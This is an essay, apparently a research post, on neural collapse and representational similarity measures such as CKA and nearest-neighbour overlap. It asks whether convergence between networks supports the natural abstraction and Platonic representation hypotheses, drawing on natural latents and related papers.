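CKA depends on how two networks group the images, not only on whether both form a simplex. A collapsed digit classifier and a collapsed clothing classifier have the same shape in their last layers, but they would generally score below 1 on a common set of images because they would group the images differently.

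### Two networks with different labels

With different labels, the score measures how far the two label sets agree. For example, let one network have ten classes and the other the same classes merged into five pairs. The entries of S are 9 and −1 for the first network, and 4 and −1 for the second. Averaging over all pairs of images, including each image with itself, gives:

| Pair of images | Share of pairs | Product of entries | Contribution |
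|---|---|---|---|
| Same original class | 1/10 | 9 × 4 | 3.6 |
| Same merged class only | 1/10 | −1 × 4 | −0.4 |
| Different merged classes | 8/10 | −1 × −1 | 0.8 |

The total is 4. The average of S_ij² is C−1 for any balanced labels, so the denominator is √(9 × 4) = 6, and CKA is 4/6 = 2/3. The value is the same whether the merged pairs are sensible, such as cats with dogs, or arbitrary, such as cats with ships.

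If the two labellings are balanced and statistically independent, an image's label in one gives no information about its label in the other. The average product of entries then equals the product of the two averages. Each average is (C−1)/C − (C−1)/C = 0, so CKA is 0, even though both networks learned from the same images.

The same method gives the score for other label sets:

| Labels of the two collapsed networks | CKA |
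|---|---|
| The same classes, real or random | 1 |
| Ten classes, and the same classes each split in two at random | 0.69 |
| Ten classes, and the same classes merged into five pairs | 0.67 |
| The 100 classes of CIFAR100, and their 20 superclasses | 0.44 |
| Ten classes merged into five pairs in two ways, with no pair in common | 0.38 |
| Independent labels | 0 |

When the labels are balanced, the score equals the square of Tschuprow's T, a standard statistic for the association between two ways of sorting the same objects. In this limit, CKA compares only the label sets.

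Real networks stop short of the limit, but with few classes CKA can be high long before collapse is complete. Suppose that only half of each network's variance lies between classes. The other half lies within classes, is spread evenly over 50 other directions, and is unrelated between the two networks. With ten classes and many images, the score is

(1/9) / (1/9 + 1/50) = 0.85

CKA is most sensitive to high-variance directions, and here the nine directions that separate the classes have the most variance. With 1,000 classes, the same total variance is spread over 999 directions, and the score falls to about 0.05.

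### New images as a control

The proof covers only images on which both networks have collapsed. Testing the networks on new images can show whether they share more than a set of labels.

Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained 20 small convolutional networks on CIFAR10 with the true labels and 20 with one fixed set of random labels. The networks trained on true labels made similar predictions on both training and test images. Those trained on random labels agreed almost perfectly on the training images, but on test images they disagreed more and more as they became more confident. In further runs from different random starts, the labels given to a test image were spread evenly over the ten classes.

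Morcos, Raghu and Bengio had found the same contrast with five networks per group in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation* (2018). Their score uses canonical correlations, which do not change under invertible linear transformations. At the output layer, the networks within each group were nearly identical on training images, but on test images only those trained on true labels were alike.

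In the later hidden layers, the random-label networks were less alike even on training images. They were no more similar to one another than to networks trained on the true labels. Full collapse would have given those layers a CKA of 1, so they had probably not collapsed fully. Canonical correlations can also give weight to small leftover variation that barely affects CKA.

### Nearest neighbours

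Other scores compare only which images lie close together. Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap takes each image's k nearest neighbours in both networks and computes

overlap = average over images i of |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

where N_A(i) and N_B(i) are the two sets of neighbours. Only the order of the distances matters. As a class collapses, all the distances within it tend to zero, but their order need not settle down. It depends on whatever variation remains.

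CIFAR10 has 5,000 training images per class, so with k = 10, all the nearest neighbours of a cat image in a nearly collapsed network are other cats. An image's neighbours in two such networks agree completely if the variation left within each class is the same apart from a rotation and a change of scale, but only at the chance rate of 10/4,999 if that variation is unrelated. CKA is close to 1 in both cases.

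| Variation left within classes | CKA | Neighbour overlap (k = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated between the networks | about 1 | 0.002 |
| The same in both networks | about 1 | 1 |
| None, with ties broken at random | 1 | 0.002 |
| None, with ties broken by the order of the images in the file | 1 | 1 |

In the last row, the software picks the first ten other cats in the file as every cat's neighbours for both networks, so the perfect agreement comes from the file order.

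Shared labels raise the overlap a little. It would be 10/49,999 for two networks with nothing in common, and ten times that for two networks that share classes but have unrelated variation within them. Overlap much above the second figure must come from structure inside the classes, such as the hidden subclasses that Yang and colleagues recovered from merged CIFAR10 classes. Neighbour overlap can detect such structure at any scale, but the structure's effect on CKA vanishes as the class clusters shrink.

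### Supervised and self-supervised networks

Comparing a classifier with a network trained without labels can show which layers agree because of the labels. In *Do Self-Supervised and Supervised Methods Learn Similar Visual Representations?*, Grigg, Busbridge and colleagues (2021) trained three ResNet50 networks on CIFAR10 with labels and three with SimCLR, a self-supervised method that matches altered versions of the same photograph. They then computed CKA on the 10,000 test images.

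ResNet50 has 16 blocks in four groups. The outputs of corresponding blocks were similar across the two methods until the three blocks of the last group, where they diverged quickly. The corrections that individual blocks add were similar only in the earliest layers, so the networks reached similar intermediate features by different steps.

Grigg and colleagues also computed CKA between each layer and the one-hot labels, a score that reaches 1 under full collapse. The score rose with depth in both the supervised and SimCLR networks, but much faster in the last group of layers in the supervised ones. The features in SimCLR's last layers instead became less sensitive to the alterations used in training.

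Shared labels can't explain the agreement in the middle layers, because SimCLR doesn't use labels. But the networks had the same architecture and training images, and either could have contributed. The comparison of the last layers is also not perfectly controlled, because SimCLR trained for 1,300 epochs and the classifiers for 300, and they used different batch sizes and alterations to the images.

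Networks trained on the same labels can still differ in their last layers. Kornblith and colleagues compared ImageNet networks trained with nine different losses. CKA between networks with different losses was high through most of the layers, and consistent differences appeared only in the last third, from about the 13th block. Full collapse would have made the last layers identical, but the losses left very different amounts of variation within classes. With 1,000 classes, that may be enough to lower CKA considerably, as in the calculation above.

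### Objectives and the choice of test images

Ciernik and colleagues (2024), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, asked whether two models that represent one set of images similarly also do so on another. They computed linear CKA between every pair of 64 pretrained vision models on each of 23 datasets. For each pair of datasets, they correlated the scores of the model pairs. The average correlation was 0.756, with a standard deviation of 0.124, so the ranking of model pairs carries over fairly well but not completely.

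The training objective affected the consistency of similarity scores across datasets more than architecture or model size did. Scores between self-supervised models were the most consistent, and scores involving supervised models were the least. However, models trained on images with captions were the most similar to each other on individual datasets.

Ciernik and colleagues suggest that supervised and image-text models fit their features to the categories they were trained on, so agreement between models on those categories carries over poorly to images of other things. One would expect this of partly collapsed networks. But the study compared existing models, whose objectives were closely tied to their training data. For instance, all the models trained on ImageNet-21k were supervised. The study also usually took the features of self-supervised models from a different kind of layer, which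 may be further from the output the model was trained to produce.

### Correcting the scores for chance

Similarity scores also have a chance level, which can grow with network size. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identify two causes in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. Wider layers have higher CKA by chance when there are few test images. Researchers also often report the best match among all pairs of layers, which gives deeper networks higher scores by chance because they have more pairs.

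The chance level of CKA on m images has an exact form, which Shi and colleagues use:

average CKA after shuffling = √(P_A P_B) / (m − 1)

P_A and P_B are the two layers' effective numbers of dimensions. A collapsed layer has P = C−1, so two collapsed layers with ten classes would score 0.009 by chance on 1,024 images. Two layers with 300 effective dimensions each would score 0.29.

Gröger and colleagues estimate the chance level by repeatedly shuffling which input of one model goes with which input of the other. They find a threshold τ that only about 5 per cent of shuffled scores exceed, and replace the unshuffled score s by (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or by zero if s is below τ. If the reported score is a maximum over layers, they take the same maximum in every shuffle.

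Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, using 1,024 images with captions, as Huh and colleagues had done. The correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability was 0.86 before the correction and 0.45 after it. For neighbour overlap, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They conclude that networks converge on which inputs are neighbours, but they find little evidence that the overall geometry converges.

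Shi and colleagues dispute the conclusion about overall geometry. They argue that correcting the maximum score over layers for chance in effect subtracts the chance level of the layers with the most effective dimensions, even when the best match is in other layers. The correction removed or reversed the increase in CKA with model size in three families of language models. In LLaMA-1, the rank correlation went from 0.68 to −0.85. When they fixed the layer in advance, at mid-depth or at the end, the corrected trend kept its sign in all four families they tested.

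The trend in neighbour overlap is not entirely reliable either. In the BLOOMZ family, leaving out a step that clips extreme feature values changed the rank correlation between overlap and model size at mid-depth from 0.84 to −0.92.

Two collapsed classifiers with the same labels have a perfect CKA, but their neighbours within each class can be almost unrelated. This is nearly the opposite of what Gröger and colleagues found. If a vision model and a language model shared only a few broad categories, their neighbour overlap at a fixed k would be inversely proportional to the number of test images. When Shi and colleagues increased that number 64-fold, from 256 to 16,384, the median overlap fell only 11-fold, from 0.091 to 0.0085. The models therefore seem to share some finer structure as well, although the overlap is small.

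### An optimiser that selects aligned solutions

Networks can also agree because of which of several equally good solutions the optimiser reaches. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (Ziyin and Chuang, 2025) shows this for deep linear networks, which multiply the input by a series of weight matrices with no non-linear steps. Each network also has fixed matrices before and after the trained ones. Two networks may differ in depth, width and fixed matrices, and one may receive an invertible linear transformation of the other's inputs. Both are trained on the same targets, which are a linear function of the original input plus random noise.

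Most of the best solutions in such a network are not aligned with one another. Multiplying a layer's features by any invertible matrix T and the next weight matrix by T⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged, but it generally changes the inner products between the inputs' features. For instance, if a layer has two uncorrelated features of equal variance, tripling one of them gives a CKA of 0.78 with the original layer, even though both versions can have the same loss.

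Stochastic gradient descent does give a reason. With a small learning rate η, it behaves approximately as if it were minimising

average loss + η × average squared length of the gradient on single examples

Enlarging a feature increases the gradient of the next weight matrix, because that gradient is proportional to the feature, and decreases the gradient of the previous matrix by the same factor. Suppose the mean squared gradients of the matrices before and after a feature are 16 and 1. Doubling the feature changes both to 4, which lowers their sum from 17 to 8, the smallest sum that rescaling the feature can produce.

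This balance determines every layer up to rotation and scale. Ziyin and Chuang prove that the solution doesn't depend on the fixed matrices or on how the inputs were transformed, so any layer of one network has a CKA of 1 with any layer of the other. The theorem describes the minimum of the combined objective and doesn't show that training reaches it. It also assumes that the networks are linear and that the remaining errors are independent of the inputs.

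Under gradient flow, which has no such penalty, the differences between the networks' starting weights persist and the alignment fails. Weight decay also breaks the alignment, because the solution it favours depends on how the inputs were transformed. But Shi and colleagues found that weight decay increased agreement between linear autoencoders, which compress their inputs and reconstruct them. Without weight decay, none of 48 pairs of runs agreed closely on CKA, however many examples they had, while with it they agreed reliably from 4,096 examples upwards. The results are compatible because those runs shared an architecture and a data distribution, so weight decay led them all to the same solution.

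*Formation of Representations in Neural Networks* (Ziyin, Chuang and colleagues, 2024) connects this kind of balance to neural collapse. In the deep linear network, the features of each layer and the gradients of the loss with respect to them vary in the same directions and proportions. For a classifier whose outputs are exact multiples of the one-hot labels, the paper proves that the last layer has all four properties of collapse if and only if it satisfies alignment conditions of this type. The proof assumes that the gradients at the output vary equally in all directions.

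In the deep linear network, any invertible linear change to one network's inputs preserves the alignment, but changing its targets, such as by measuring one of them in different units, generally destroys it. Ziyin and Chuang note that no experiment has yet confirmed this prediction about the targets.

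## Whether collapse counts as evidence for natural abstractions

No published work seems to infer natural abstractions from neural collapse. The closest thing is a citation. Huh and colleagues list the 2020 paper on neural collapse among works suggesting that practical learners pick up which events occur together, although that paper did not test this. The argument has to be put together from general claims about convergence:

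1. Networks of different designs, starting from different random weights, approach the same last-layer geometry.
2. If the world has summaries that a wide variety of learners come to use, independent networks should end up agreeing.
3. Without such summaries, the agreement would be unlikely.
4. Neural collapse is therefore evidence that the world has such summaries.

The first premise holds within the limits of the experiments. The second is vaguer than it looks. LessWrong's wiki entry *Natural Abstraction* defines the hypothesis as a claim about which concepts learners use and doesn't mention how those concepts should be arranged. If anything, a learner with natural concepts should keep cats closer to dogs than to trucks, but a simplex places all three the same distance apart. The argument fails at the third premise.

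### The likelihood test

An observation O supports a hypothesis H only if O is more probable when H is true than when it is false:

odds of H after O = odds of H before O × P(O given H) / P(O given not H)

Neural collapse is weak evidence that the classes in a dataset follow divisions that many kinds of learner would find, because balanced training on one-hot labels drives a wide enough network's class means towards a simplex even when the labels are random. If the probability of coming close to a simplex were 0.95 for natural classes and 0.90 for other classes, the likelihood ratio would be 1.06, and observing collapse would raise the probability that the classes are natural from 50 per cent to only 51 per cent. Training twenty more networks on the same labels would add little, because the labels and the loss already explain why the networks agree.

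The ratio is not exactly 1, because natural classes are easier to collapse than random labels, which require a wider network. The width or training time a network needs therefore gives some information about the classes. But that information is about how alike the images in a class are, which one could measure without training a network to collapse.

The same test applies to similarity scores. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) studied language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that models with random weights are more similar to one another than trained models are. If training doesn't make a high score more likely, the score alone can't be evidence of what the models have learned. The paper attributes the similarity that remains after training to shared architecture and data.

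### Observations with ratios further from 1

Other facts about classifiers are more informative, but they count against different rivals to H.

One rival hypothesis is that the labels have nothing to do with the images. This is easy to rule out for CIFAR10, because a good network labels about 95 per cent of new images correctly, which would be practically impossible if the labels were random. Collapse does not guarantee such accuracy, however. *CÆNL* (2026) cites an analysis by Hong and Ling of shallow networks in which collapse can coexist with poor generalisation when the signal in the data is weak.

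However, a class that a network recognises in new images can still be an arbitrary grouping of real kinds. In the merged-class experiment of Yang and colleagues, a probe could still tell aeroplanes from dogs in new images, so the features must also be good enough to recognise "aeroplane or dog" in new images. Few people would call that class a natural abstraction.

The recovery of the original classes counts against this second rival explanation. The labels never separated aeroplanes from dogs, and we wouldn't expect clustering to find that division if it were arbitrary. People did make the task easier by choosing which kinds of thing to include. For instance, CIFAR10 has cars and large trucks, but its creators deliberately left out pickup trucks, so part of the gap between the two classes comes from that choice.

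A classifier's mistakes are informative for a similar reason. ImageNet has about 120 breeds of dog among its 1,000 classes, so if errors on one breed fell evenly on all the other classes, about 12 per cent would be other breeds. A much higher share would suggest that the network groups dogs together, even though its one-hot labels don't. *Hypernym Bias* (2025) offers a way to measure such groups by computing the collapse measures for hypernyms, broader categories that were not used as training labels. Some confusion between breeds could still come from the labels, because human labellers also mix up breeds.

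In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) matched images to text without any examples of which goes with which. They took an image network trained without labels and a separately trained text network, and used an existing method to find the rotation that best fits a cloud of image features to a cloud of caption features. None of the captions described any of the images. When they used this rotation to classify CIFAR10 images by the names of the classes, the accuracy was 86 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for guessing.

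This matching would be impossible with two collapsed networks. A simplex looks the same however one permutes its corners, so with ten classes, all 3,628,800 ways to match the corners of one simplex to those of another fit equally well. The matching works only because both networks place some kinds of thing closer together than others, in similar ways.

| Observation | Counts against labels unrelated to the images | Counts against an arbitrary grouping of real kinds | Counts against a division specific to human interests |
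|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex in the last layer | No | No | No |
| Correct labels for new images | Yes | No | No |
| Recovery of unlabelled subclasses | Yes | Yes | No |
| Errors that stay within broader kinds | Yes | Yes | No |
| Matching of images and text without pairs | Yes | Yes | No |

The last column is "No" throughout because people took all the photographs and wrote all the captions.

### Natural latents

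A grouping such as "aeroplane or dog" seems unnatural, but the natural abstraction hypothesis needs a definition that explains why. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, propose one. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who observe the same two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. The agents make the same predictions about these parts, but they may explain them with different latent variables, meaning quantities that they do not observe directly. A latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

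- **Mediation:** X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy:** each part alone determines Λ, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

The temperature of a gas in equilibrium approximately meets both conditions. Any moderately large chunk of the gas is enough to estimate the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the molecules in one chunk provide almost no information about those in a distant chunk. The colour of a bicycle in a photograph is an example of redundancy, because many small patches of the picture each show it.

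Whether a variable is natural depends on how one divides the world into parts. A single roll of a biased die reveals little about the bias, so the bias is not redundant over single rolls. But with 1,000 rolls, the first 500 and the last 500 give nearly the same estimate of the bias, and the two halves are independent given the bias. The bias is therefore approximately natural over the two halves.

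Wentworth and Lorell prove that any latent that meets the mediation condition determines any latent that meets the redundancy condition. The mediator has to carry everything that X₁ and X₂ have in common, including any redundant latent. So if Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of any mediator Bob uses. If Bob's latent is also natural, each determines the other.

The converse also holds. Bob could use X₁ or X₂ as his latent, since either one trivially mediates between the two. For Alice to be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, she must therefore be able to compute it from either part alone, which is the redundancy condition.

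The theorem allows for errors, measured in bits. The mediation error is the information that X₁ and X₂ still share once Λ is known. The redundancy error is the uncertainty about Λ that remains after seeing one part. Any mediator determines a redundant latent to within the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error.

Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a coin of unknown bias, flipped in two batches of 1,000. The latent is whether heads or tails came up more often in the first batch. Knowing the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about this, mostly from coins that are nearly fair. The theorem therefore guarantees that knowing the bias leaves at most 0.12 bits on average.

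### Real, merged and random labels

To apply these conditions to class labels, let X₁ and X₂ be two photographs of the same object. Suppose that there are ten equally common kinds of object, that either photograph reveals the kind, and that the photographs have nothing else in common. The errors for four ways of labelling the objects are then:

| Label given to each object | Redundancy error (bits) | Mediation error (bits) |
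|---|---|---|
| Its kind | 0 | 0 |
| Its kind, with the kinds merged into five pairs | 0 | 1 |
| Its kind, with each kind split in two at random | 1 | 0 |
| One of ten labels at random | 3.32 | 3.32 |

Only the first label is a natural latent. "Aeroplane or dog" fails the mediation condition, because two photographs of the same object also have in common whether it is an aeroplane or a dog. A random half of the dogs fails the redundancy condition, because you can't tell from a photograph which half a dog belongs to. The random label fails both conditions as badly as possible. But balanced training on any of the four labels leads to a simplex, with ten, five, twenty and ten corners respectively.

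Collapse resembles the redundancy condition, but only on the training set. If every training photograph were cut in half, no two halves would be alike, so a network with enough memory could look up the correct label from either half, even if the labels were random. Redundancy would then hold perfectly on these photographs but fail on all others. The conditions are therefore informative only if they are also applied to new photographs, where networks trained on random labels fail.

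Two real photographs of the same dog share more than those in the example, including the dog's breed, coat colour and perhaps a collar. If every kind had four equally common breeds, visible in both pictures, the mediation error for the kind would rise from 0 to 2 bits. Most class labels are therefore close to redundant but far from mediators. The natural latent between two photographs of the same dog, if there is one, would contain much more information than the label "dog".

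Redundancy is still enough for a useful guarantee. If a network identifies which of ten classes an object belongs to in 95 per cent of single photographs, each photograph leaves at most 0.45 of the original 3.32 bits of uncertainty about the label. By the theorem, any latent that fully explains what two photographs of an object have in common then leaves at most 0.89 bits. Even a learner of a completely different design would need latents that contain most of the distinction between cats, dogs and trucks, as long as those latents explained the connection between the photographs. This conclusion follows from the network's accuracy on single photographs and does not depend on the shape of its last layer.

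The guarantee applies to learners that predict observations from one another. Wentworth and Lorell expect natural latents to be common in such learners, at least when part of the system can carry only limited information, because a natural latent is the smallest possible mediator. The guarantee does not cover classifiers, which predict labels from photographs and do not need to account for what two photographs of a dog have in common. A completely collapsed classifier would discard breed and coat, which any mediator has to keep.

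### Human categories in pixels

The best argument that we can learn about the world from a classifier starts with its labels. People used the word "cat" long before anyone built a neural network, and they learned it by living with cats. Yet a network that has seen only 5,000 small photographs of cats can apply the word correctly to new ones. People chose the label, but their choice didn't guarantee that it could be predicted from pixels. So the things people call cats must share a regularity that a very different learner can find with far less experience.

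This is a good argument, and its strength depends on how much help the network needs from labels. Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must rule out nearly all possible meanings before they hear the word. Five yes-or-no examples can distinguish at most 32 candidate meanings, so a child who understands "cat" after five must have started with few candidates.

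CIFAR10's labels provide far more help. The 50,000 training labels contain about 166,000 bits, which is enough to specify any balanced assignment of the images to ten classes, including a random one. A network could therefore learn a division that it would never have found without the labels. Learners that find the same classes from few or no labelled examples are better evidence that the classes are natural. Experiments on neural collapse use fully labelled datasets, so they cannot provide this evidence.

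The network may also not have learned the human category. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* discusses adversarial images, in which a change that people can barely see makes a classifier label the image a toaster with high confidence. The network's category agrees with the human one on ordinary photographs but differs on images like these.

The post describes a remedy by Fort and a co-author, who trained classifiers on several resolutions of each image at once and required the answers to be consistent. Fooling these networks took changes that people could understand, such as colouring an elephant green and adding spikes to turn it into a dinosaur. Ordinary classifiers can use the same one-hot labels and approach the same simplex, but they learn categories less like ours. We therefore can't tell from the last-layer geometry which kind of category a network has learned.

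### Many tasks and large models

Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect convergence in general:

- **Tasks:** fewer representations can solve many tasks than can solve a few, so training on more tasks narrows the options.
- **Capacity:** if there is a best representation for an objective, larger models are more likely to find it.
- **Simplicity:** networks favour simple solutions, and larger ones do so more strongly.

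They also have evidence for the argument from tasks. Among 78 vision models, they found that those that did well on more tasks in a standard benchmark represented images more similarly. They give ImageNet classification as an example of a single task, which constrains a representation less than a training objective that covers many tasks. Vision models trained with captions became less aligned with language models after further training on ImageNet labels.

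On this view, networks trained on a single set of labels should converge the least. Neural collapse fits this prediction poorly, since a single set of labels is enough to make collapsed networks agree perfectly on their training images. This happens because the arguments from capacity and simplicity apply even when the labels are random and reflect nothing about the world. Larger networks still come closer to the simplex, and weight decay still favours it. Only the argument from tasks links the shared solution to reality, and only if the tasks depend on facts about the world.

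Training on more tasks would change the geometry. If a network had to predict whether the thing in a picture breathes, has fur, runs on fuel or fits through a cat flap, cats and dogs would share most of their answers. Their targets would therefore be closer to each other than to those of trucks, and so would their features. People would still choose the questions, but the answers would depend on the things in the pictures.

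Huh and colleagues acknowledge that their mathematical argument assumes every observation captures the full state of the world, which neither a photograph nor a caption does. They also expect systems built for narrow purposes to find shortcuts that may have little to do with reality. The highest overlap of nearest neighbours they found between vision and language models is only 0.16 out of 1, and they leave open whether this is strong agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement.

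### Who decides what belongs together

Balestriero and LeCun replace part of the conjecture with a theorem about joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs). These networks learn from positive pairs, which are pairs of inputs that should have similar features. A second term in the loss keeps the features from all becoming the same.

Suppose one network learns from images and another from text, and their positive pairs connect the same states of the world. If every input identifies its state and the best solution is unique up to rotation, the two networks learn the same features up to rotation, even though neither trains on the other's data.

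A small calculation relates this theorem to neural collapse. In the version that Balestriero and LeCun analyse most fully, training minimises the average squared distance between paired features, which must have zero mean, equal variance in every direction and no correlations. If two images count as a pair whenever they share a label, and there are C balanced classes and C−1 feature dimensions, then sending each class to a single point reduces the distance to zero. The constraints then force the C points to form a simplex.

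The calculation doesn't require sensible labels. If someone assigned scenes to classes at random and used those classes to pair the photographs and the captions, the image network and the text network would still agree perfectly. The theorem guarantees that the networks agree on whatever the pairs have in common, so its relevance to reality depends on where the pairs come from.

Balestriero and LeCun compared three ways of training a text network with 109 million parameters on the same texts. They measured how much its nearest neighbours overlapped with those of an image network:

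| Training method | Neighbour overlap |
|---|---|
| Pairs of texts about the same image | 0.184 |
| Next-word prediction | 0.111 |
| Pairs of masked copies of one text | 0.088 |

The first network even beat a language model with 72 billion parameters, which scored 0.154. Two texts about one photograph describe the same scene in different words, so the features have to capture the scene. When the pair is two masked copies of one text, they also share wording, and some of the features represent that wording.

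Pairs of this kind are better evidence than class labels, because whether two texts describe the same photograph is a matter of fact rather than convention. But in this experiment, an automatic captioner wrote two of the three texts for each web image, and its vision component had already learned from images paired with text. In a smaller comparison, replacing the captioner's texts with a paraphrase of the original web text lowered the overlap from 0.107 to 0.060.

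### Shared pressures

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* treats agreement between learners as a case of convergent evolution. Sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs have similar bodies because they all had to swim fast. But the similarity also depends on having a backbone, which evolved only once. Squid hunt in the same water without one and look very different. In the same way, learners may share an abstraction because they face similar data and pressures, and may lose it when the architecture or objective changes.

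According to the post, some abstractions do come from the world itself, and natural latents are one source of convergence. The post's objection is that, although natural abstractions would make similar learners agree, such agreement does not show that the learners' abstractions are natural.

A commenter replies that the pressures that matter are nearly universal: predicting well and using time and memory efficiently. The commenter adds that if learners needed more than these to agree, the hypothesis would be too weak to be interesting. This is the right standard, since almost any learner would face both pressures.

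Neural collapse appears to meet the standard, because cross-entropy rewards prediction and weight decay encourages economy. But the classifier has to predict an arbitrary list of labels, so the result is arbitrary even though the pressures are universal. The simplex also depends on more specific choices, and graded labels, unequal class sizes or a switch from Adam to AdamW can each disrupt it. A reader of *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* had already advised that work on convergence should account for the biases of the loss function and the learning algorithm.

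Another commenter on the 2026 post objects that whether things form a cluster depends on how you measure similarity. Colours that are close in one colour coordinate system can be far apart in another. Neural collapse is an extreme example, because for almost any labelling, a wide enough network can construct a space in which each class is nearly a point. A tight cluster in a learned space is therefore not evidence of a natural kind.

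A defender of natural abstractions replies that work on them usually relies on information theory, which does not depend on the choice of coordinates. For example, a reversible change to the coordinates of X₁ or X₂ does not change the error in either of the two conditions for a natural latent.

Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026), in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, apply similar reasoning to brains as well as networks. An Umwelt is the part of the world that a particular organism can sense and act on. Bees see ultraviolet patterns on flowers that people cannot see, and a bee with a larger brain would still not see the world as a person does. Bosch and colleagues argue that representations agree where such constraints overlap and differ where they do not.

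Bosch and colleagues contrast this with the view that all good systems converge on a single best representation, so that any differences are noise. If differences come from constraints instead, they should be systematic. Bosch and colleagues point to variation between species, between people and between networks. For example, many image classifiers rely on texture where people rely on shape.

In neural collapse, the shared optimum comes from the labels and the loss, and the departures from it contain the information about the images. This is almost the opposite of the view that differences are noise. Averaging away the remaining variation within classes as error would remove the difference between cats and ships that Yang and colleagues recovered.

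### From agreement to reality

Some critics accept that networks converge but question whether they converge on reality. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) considers the evidence for convergence overwhelming but notes that there is no consensus on what the representations converge to.

*Reality and Practice*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, argues that the mathematics behind the Platonic representation hypothesis is purely relational. The mathematics compares similarities between inputs, and the shared solution it identifies is a table of which things occur together in the data. The paper argues that the idea of a single ideal reality is an addition to this mathematics. It instead proposes an account based on Wittgenstein's later philosophy, in which categories are useful compressions held together by family resemblance. On this account,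 what people do with images and language connects the two, within physical limits, and changes over time.

On the family resemblance account, the members of a category resemble one another in overlapping ways, with no feature common to all of them. One-hot labels fit this account poorly because they mark every dog as equally and completely a dog, and a collapsed network does the same. If human categories do work by family resemblance, collapse removes their characteristic structure.

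Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, also accept that networks trained on text, images, sound and brain activity share some structure. They list other possible sources for it, including the training algorithms, the way human brains process information, and the environments people live in on Earth. Neural collapse is a clear example of structure that comes from the training algorithm. Networks trained without labels avoid that problem, but not the influence of human environments. Data from instruments not designed around human senses would be a better test.

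Landau and Keren (2026) argue in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that agreement also leaves open what a feature stands for. They draw on a problem raised by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose a brain state occurs whenever someone sees a dog, but also when they see a horse in bad light. Correlation alone cannot settle whether the state means "dog" and is sometimes mistaken, or means "dog, or horse in bad light" and is always right. The same question would remain even if two systems agreed on every input.

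The merged classes let us study this puzzle experimentally. One corner of the simplex in Yang and colleagues' network corresponds to "aeroplane or dog", and this disjunction is the correct reading because the labels put aeroplanes and dogs in one class. The corners would have the same geometry if the class contained only dogs.

Landau and Keren suggest that what a state represents depends on its function, and especially on how other parts of the system use it. In a classifier, only the linear layer uses the last-layer features. It uses them to classify a picture as "cat or ship", which doesn't require telling cats from ships. An outside probe can still separate the cats from the ships, so the features contain that information, but by this standard the network does not represent it.
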